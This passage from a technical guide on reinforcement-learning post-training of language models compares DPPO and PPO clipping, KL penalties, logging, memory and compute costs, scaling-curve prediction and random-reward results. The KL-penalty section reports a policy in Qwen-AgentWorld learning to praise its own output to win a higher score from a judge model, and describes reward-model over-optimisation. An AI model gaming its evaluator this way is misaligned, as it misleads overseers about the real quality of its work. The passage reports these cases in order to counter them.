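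| Change in probability | Ratio | PPO, limit of 20% | Probability moved | DPPO, limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 2.00 | Blocks further change | 0.001 | Allows it |
| 0.90 to 0.75 | 0.83 | Allows it | 0.15 | Blocks further change |
| 0.50 to 0.35 | 0.70 | Blocks further change | 0.15 | Blocks further change |
| 0.05 to 0.005 | 0.10 | Blocks further change | 0.045 | Allows it |

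PPO stops the change in the first row, which hardly affects the policy, but allows the change in the second, which moves 150 times as much probability. It can never stop a token's probability from rising if it is already above 83%, because even reaching 100% would be a relative increase of less than 20%.

The simplest version of DPPO measures only the change in the sampled token's probability. The ideal measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over the whole vocabulary, but computing it takes too much memory. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) writes PPO's limit as $|\pi/\mu - 1| \le \epsilon$ and DPPO's as $|\pi - \mu| \le \delta$, where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the answer. DPPO sets a token's gradient to zero only if the token is beyond the limit and the update would push it further away. A version that tracked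 the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well as the simplest one.

Qi and colleagues looked for the updates that cause collapse by taking an algorithm with no limit on updates and blocking as few as possible. They prevented collapse by blocking only tokens in wrong answers whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more, which made up at most 0.5% of all updates. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, the run still collapsed. A plausible explanation is that penalizing a token to which the model assigns a very high probability damages what the model learned in pretraining.

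In larger runs on about 13,000 maths problems with verifiable rewards, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and CISPO and remained stable in five settings, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. On the mixture-of-experts base model, DPPO without rollout router replay outperformed the other algorithms even when they used it. Ivison and colleagues independently found DPPO more stable than GRPO in their pilot runs and adopted it with a limit of 0.1.

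The last row of the table shows a possible weakness of DPPO. With a limit of 0.1, it never stops a token whose probability starts below 10% from falling to zero, even if that token begins a rare but valuable line of reasoning. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues removed PPO's lower limit for tokens below 10%. Learning was much faster at first, but entropy then collapsed. Removing the upper limit as well avoided the collapse, presumably because useful rare tokens could then recover quickly. Entropy is still worth monitoring when training with DPPO.

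GLM-5 and Kimi K3 each use their own mask to address the same drift. GLM-5 uses IcePop, while Kimi K3 sets an interval for the logarithm of the ratio. Both masks drop the gradient of tokens outside their limits. Because they still rely on ratios, they may also discard harmless changes to rare tokens. In *Ring-Zero*'s comparison, adding IcePop to the standard ratio delayed the collapse from about update 800 to about 2,700 but did not prevent it. The comparison used one model and one set of limits, so it doesn't show that GLM-5's own setup is unstable.

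### Learned rewards still need a brake

A limit on each update cannot replace the KL penalty when the reward is learned, because the policy can still drift far from its starting point over many updates. DPPO measures change from the policy that generated the latest answers, which changes with every batch. With a limit of 0.1, a token's probability can still fall from 95% to 5% in about nine batches. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes reward always gives the highest-scoring answer, even when the reward model scored that answer highest by mistake.

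Ono and colleagues found that a penalty of $\beta = 0.001$ was too small to stop the true reward from collapsing in their summarisation runs, even with their own more cautious method. At 0.01, ordinary RL still over-optimised. The penalty was therefore necessary in these runs, but it was not enough on its own to prevent over-optimisation.

Qi and colleagues also tried DPPO with a learned reward model, and it raised the learned reward faster and further than GRPO in both of their settings. However, faster optimisation can also lead the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner. The trained Qwen3-4B model won 80.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after adjustment for length, but a model judges those comparisons, and human comparisons are still missing.

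The penalty also does little to prevent tricks that raise the reward through a small change in the output. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the policy learned to praise its own output to get a higher score from a judge model. If the reference model would add such a sentence 1% of the time, always adding it increases the divergence by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, which at $\beta = 0.01$ lowers the reward by only 0.046. The team instead hid the policy's reasoning from the judge, marked which part was the final answer, and based some of the reward on an automated check.

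A stronger penalty can outweigh the reward signal when rewards for a prompt hardly vary. *RAGEN v2* gives this as a reason why answers stop depending on the prompt, and its remedy is to train on prompts with more varied rewards.

For a learned reward, a small KL penalty is therefore the safer default, combined with a limit on the size of each update and regular outside evaluation. A team that drops the penalty needs to stop training as soon as the outside score falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping early had much the same effect as a penalty. DPO has no separate penalty to drop, because $\beta$ is part of the loss. DPO's loss can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less likely, so some teams add the ordinary SFT loss on that answer.

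### What to log

Averages can hide the first signs of trouble. Microsoft (2026) describes instability that starts when a tool's output puts the model in a situation that the reference model would rarely produce. The resulting noise builds up over a long trajectory, while overall entropy, reward and KL can look normal. An agent's log should therefore separate the tokens written just after a tool's output from the rest. The most useful quantities are:

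- the average and largest difference between the engines' log-probabilities, and the age of the answers
- the share of tokens whose updates the limit blocks, separately for good and bad answers
- KL from the reference model, even when $\beta$ is zero
- entropy, along with how much less likely an answer becomes when paired with another prompt
- length for right and wrong answers, and the share that hit the limit
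- each part of the reward, and the share of groups in which all rewards are equal
- the number of turns, the share of tool calls that succeed, and sandbox errors
- a score that plays no part in training

### The order of diagnosis

The first curve to change is more informative than the one that changed most. If the learned reward is still rising while the outside score falls, the likely cause is over-optimisation, and the remedies are to stop earlier, raise $\beta$ or collect new labels. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work:

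1. Read answers from before and after the change, and look for sandbox failures, timeouts and grading errors.
2. Score the same answers with both engines and identical weights. If the probabilities differ noticeably, fix the precision, chat template or expert routing before changing the algorithm.
3. Repeat a short stretch with fresh answers and one update per batch. If the run becomes stable, the delay or the number of updates was probably the cause.
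4. Check that the limit on updates uses the inference engine's original probabilities, and count the tokens in bad answers that have lost more than half a point of probability.
5. Check for bonuses that an agent can collect without making progress, and for length penalties on wrong answers.
6. Change $\beta$ or the learning rate only after these checks, since either can delay a collapse without removing its cause.

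After a fix, the run should restart from a checkpoint saved before any curve showed the problem, because many bad updates may already have changed the weights by the time the reward falls.

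## Estimating cost and predicting results at larger scale

Teams usually choose an algorithm and its settings in small trials and then pay for one large run. They can calculate how much memory that run will need with simple arithmetic and measure its speed from a few updates. The final score is harder to predict, because a method that leads in a short trial can fall behind in a long one.

### Memory

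Mixed-precision training with the Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weights and gradients take 2 bytes each, and the optimiser's 32-bit copy of the weights and two running averages take 4 bytes each. A frozen model needs only its 16-bit weights, or 2 bytes per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB to train and 14 GB if frozen.

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Total |
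|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 252 GB |
| GRPO or RLOO with a KL penalty | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| GRPO or RLOO without a KL penalty | Policy | Reward model | 126 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |

The table assumes that all the models are the same size, but OpenAI trained the largest InstructGPT with a much smaller reward model. If a program supplies the reward and there is no KL penalty, only the policy's 112 GB is needed.

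These totals leave out the memory needed for generation and for activations, the intermediate results that training stores for each token. Activation memory grows with the number and length of the answers. For generation, the inference engine usually holds its own 14 GB copy of the policy, along with a cache of intermediate results for every token it has processed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so 32 answers of 16,000 tokens each need about 67 GB. DPO on a fixed dataset requires no generation, so it needs less memory in practice than penalty-free GRPO, although both come to 126 GB in the table.

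### Why generation takes so long

Generating answers is slower than training on them because a model has to write tokens one at a time, reading its weights from memory at each step, while training can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes 50–80% of the time per update. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 64 of its 80 GPUs for generation and 16 for training.

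A few very long answers make this worse. Hu and colleagues found that the 99th percentile of answer length was more than ten times the median. In synchronous training, the whole batch waits for the slowest answer. If 63 of 64 answers take one minute and the last takes ten, the 64 slots are busy only 11% of the time on average.

### What asynchronous generation saves

In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate answers with slightly older weights while others update the policy. Suppose a batch takes 60 seconds to generate and 40 seconds to train on. Running the two steps one after the other takes 100 seconds per batch, while running them at the same time takes 60. Overlap alone can at most double the speed, and any further gain comes from not waiting for the slowest answers to finish.

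*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the savings on maths and on two tasks with learned rewards, summarisation and a chatbot. The table adds three later results on reasoning tasks, from *MOLT* (2026), *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) and *DORA*.

| Study | Task and model | Gain over synchronous training |
|---|---|---|
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25% faster |
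| Noukhovitch and colleagues | Chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B | 40% faster |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | Grade-school maths, Rho 1B | 68% faster |
| *MOLT* | Maths, 1.5B reasoning model | 2.4 times as fast |
| *Periodic Asynchrony* | Grade-school maths | 2 times as fast |
| *DORA* | Open-source benchmarks | Up to 2.12 times as fast |

The asynchronous *MOLT* run made 12,000 updates in 68.55 hours, compared with 164.77 hours for the synchronous run. Halfway through, average accuracy was 48.80% for the asynchronous run and 48.91% for the synchronous one. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* reports gains of four times or more on tasks that include preference tuning, but it also changes the algorithm, so asynchrony may not explain all of the gain.

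The simplest way to deal with long answers is to discard the unfinished ones, but this biases the training data towards short answers. *PipelineRL* (2025) sends new weights to the generators while they are still writing, so a single answer can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) does the same in a large run and discards answers that span too many versions. DORA finishes each answer with the version that started it. *PipelineRL* also notes that its method helps less with few GPUs, because each one is busy anyway, and with very many, because the time to write a single long answer limits the speed.

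Training on stale answers, generated by an earlier version of the policy, reduces how much the policy learns and can make training unstable. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarization runs, PPO did about as well with two updates per batch as with one, but got steadily worse as the number rose towards 64. Online DPO was the least affected by stale answers. Larger policies were less affected than smaller ones, while using a larger reward model made no difference. Time to reach a given score is therefore a better basis for comparing systems than time per update, which doesn't measure how much the policy learned.

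### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and maths problems that a program checked. Every 100 updates, they measured the average pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the training dataset. They then fitted the pass rate $R$ after compute $C$ with a sigmoid curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

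$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL, the paper's final recipe, $A$ was 0.610, $B$ was 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ was 2,542 GPU-hours. On that curve, the model has made 90% of its total gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000.

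In their largest test, they fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores stayed close to the prediction. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, although the run levelled off near 0.65. The sigmoid is clearly the better choice here, but the test was easier than it sounds because the fitted curve had already covered 93% of its total rise by 50,000 GPU-hours.

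### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

Khatri and colleagues first tested changes to a GRPO-like baseline in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and several appeared to raise the ceiling. Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61, and the CISPO and GSPO losses both reached higher ceilings than DAPO's. It also helped to drop problems whose answers all had the same reward, and to stop using problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. How they normalised advantages made little difference.

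They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and ran leave-one-out tests, each of which changed one choice back to the baseline's version and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings differed by no more than about 0.02, the margin of error, and the runs differed mainly in speed. When they refitted the curves with a shared ceiling, $B$ was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the version with DAPO's loss.

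A change can raise the best performance a weak recipe can reach but only speed up training with a strong one, probably because some of the changes fix the same fault. For example, higher precision reduces the mismatch between the training and inference engines, and CISPO seems less sensitive to that mismatch than DAPO. A paper that tests a new change on a weak baseline may therefore overstate how much it would improve a strong recipe.

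Changes to the scale of training had clearer effects on the ceiling:

| Run | Ceiling $A$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8B model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Length limit of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batches of 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 |
| 8, 24 or 32 answers per prompt instead of 16, same batch size | 0.585–0.595 | 2,542–3,054 |

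Khatri and colleagues contradict themselves on the effect of asynchronous generation. In the abstract, they list the off-policy method among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in an appendix they write that PipelineRL also raises the performance ceiling. Their main comparison shows similar ceilings, so the evidence for a speed gain is stronger than the evidence for a higher ceiling.

The weaker recipes also became unstable at different compute budgets. The baseline failed after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Versions with one improvement each lasted longer, to about 5,000 with a looser DAPO clipping limit, 6,000 with the precision fix and 7,000 with CISPO. A GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's failed after about 6,000. A trial that stopped at 3,000 would have missed all of these failures. Training typically became unstable once 10–15% of answers were cut off at the length limit, so a rise in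 this share is a warning sign. In ScaleRL's 8-billion-parameter runs, it stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. CISPO was the most dependable loss in these experiments but the most likely to collapse in *Ring-Zero*, so its stability probably depends on the rest of the recipe.

### Later studies with verifiable rewards

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such curves also predict scores outside the training data. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 updates, fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and then continued training to 350 updates. Both curves fitted the first 200 updates with an average $R^2$ above 0.99, so the fits could not show which curve would hold later. After that, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off as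 the sigmoid predicted. Predictions were reliable for maths and much less so for coding and planning.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more from the same compute and data, though this advantage began to level off with size. When data was scarce, the total amount of training mattered more than the number of different problems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's pretraining loss predicts its score after RL well, and better than its score after SFT alone.

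Another question is how to divide a fixed budget. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines the budget as problems per batch, times answers per problem, times updates. In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models, the best number of answers per problem rose with the budget, then leveled off. On easier problems, 2,048 answers did no better than 512. More answers made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare solutions to hard ones. Khatri and colleagues found that the number of answers per problem had little effect, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed.

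*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) weighs how many more answers a larger batch needs against how much faster the GPUs produce them. If doubling the batch means the policy needs 20% more answers to reach the same score, but the system processes 50% more per hour, training takes 80% as long.

### Scaling with learned rewards

All of the studies above that fit compute curves use rewards from programs that check answers. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) is the closest large study of RLHF. Its reward model learned from preference pairs and from labels of right and wrong answers to reasoning tasks, and its policies had 9 to 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks shrank from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Most of the improvement came early in training, though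 the learned reward kept rising. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of one helped, but sampling 16 added little and lowered the score on AlignBench, a test of general preferences.

This seems to conflict with the finding that larger Qwen models learn more efficiently. One possible explanation is that a fixed reward model's mistakes limit how much a strong policy can improve, and Hou and colleagues also suspect the reward model. But a stronger policy also has less room to improve on the same tests. Hou and colleagues did not fit a curve and test it at a larger budget, so their study shows diminishing returns but does not predict them.

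Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, do offer a formula for learned rewards. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed from the reference model, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

With few comparisons, a larger KL budget adds no true reward and risks over-optimisation, while with a small KL budget, extra comparisons are wasted. When the number of comparisons is the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the gain by only about 12%. The formula fitted the experiments with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. However, the preferences came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people, and the experiments used best-of-n selection or reweighted existing answers instead of running RL. None of these studies shows that a short RL run on human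 preferences can predict a long one.

### When a short trial picks the wrong method

The fitted values for ScaleRL show how a ranking can reverse. If the runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 answers both start from an assumed pass rate of 0.30, the fitted curves give pass rates of 0.58 for the small batch and 0.43 for the large one after 8,000 GPU-hours. The large batch overtakes only after about 38,000 GPU-hours. Longer answers show the same pattern, as do larger groups in the *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments. A trial therefore needs to run each method until its curve starts to bend, or at least long enough to show whether the gap is closing.

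Random variation between runs can also decide a ranking. Khatri and colleagues repeated ScaleRL three times, and the fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015 either way. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, but most studies provide less. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two equally good methods run once each will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. If each method's score is averaged over five seeds, that happens about 4% of the time. Small benchmarks add more noise. A model that answers each of 30 competition problems once and gets half of them right has a standard error of about 9 points.

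### Random rewards and the Qwen models

A well-known 2025 experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues shows the risk of relying on one model family. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to a later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained the same way, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

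This is surprising because a random reward is unrelated to the answer, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to PPO's clipping, which restricts unlikely tokens more than it restricts likely ones, so random updates may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, and if it is also more accurate when it does so, its score goes up.

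Others suspect that the model had seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined problems that the model solved only after training on spurious rewards. The model had also become better at completing the text of these problems on MATH-500, which suggests memorization, but not on the newer LiveMathBench.

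Some of the gain may come only from formatting. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template sharply lowers the base model's score, and that RL mostly restores the score it gets without the template. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change the model's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which the clipping bias was too small to matter and some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

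*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) runs the experiment on OLMo 2 with random tokens in place of the maths questions. Training with a maths instruction around the tokens had a very different effect from training on the tokens alone, even though neither prompt contained a real problem. Two checkpoints trained on identical answers and identical random rewards also changed by different amounts. If a model already has useful behaviours, the instruction seems to bring them out, and random updates can then strengthen them.

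These explanations are compatible, and the studies differ too much in prompts, clipping and models to rank the explanations. Regardless of the explanation, if random rewards can add 21 points on this model and benchmark, a new method's 20-point gain there is not evidence that the model learned anything from the method's reward.

Differences between families are not limited to contaminated tests. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. (The Gemma model had already been through instruction tuning, which may account for part of this.)

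### A comparison that should carry over

A comparison of two algorithms is more likely to hold for other teams if it meets these conditions:

- It reports total GPU-hours, including generation and scoring, as well as the number of answers and the peak memory per GPU.
- Both methods get the same number of tuning runs, and the baseline includes known fixes such as a 32-bit output layer.
- The runs share the same length limit, batch size and maximum age of answers, or the study varies these for both methods.
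- Scores cover the whole run. Any fitted curve uses only the first part, and the rest tests the prediction.
- Each method has several seeds, and the results include the runs that collapsed.
- The models come from at least two families, preferably in more than one size.
- A control run uses random rewards, and the starting model gets its best prompt, with and without the chat template.
- At least one benchmark is newer than the models' training data.
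- For RLHF, both methods train against the same learned reward, and people compare the finished models. The labels need a budget of their own.

Few teams can afford all of this. Ten runs are enough to test two methods on two model families with two seeds each, plus one random-reward control per family. That is too few to detect a difference of one or two points, but it can show whether a large gain holds for both model families.
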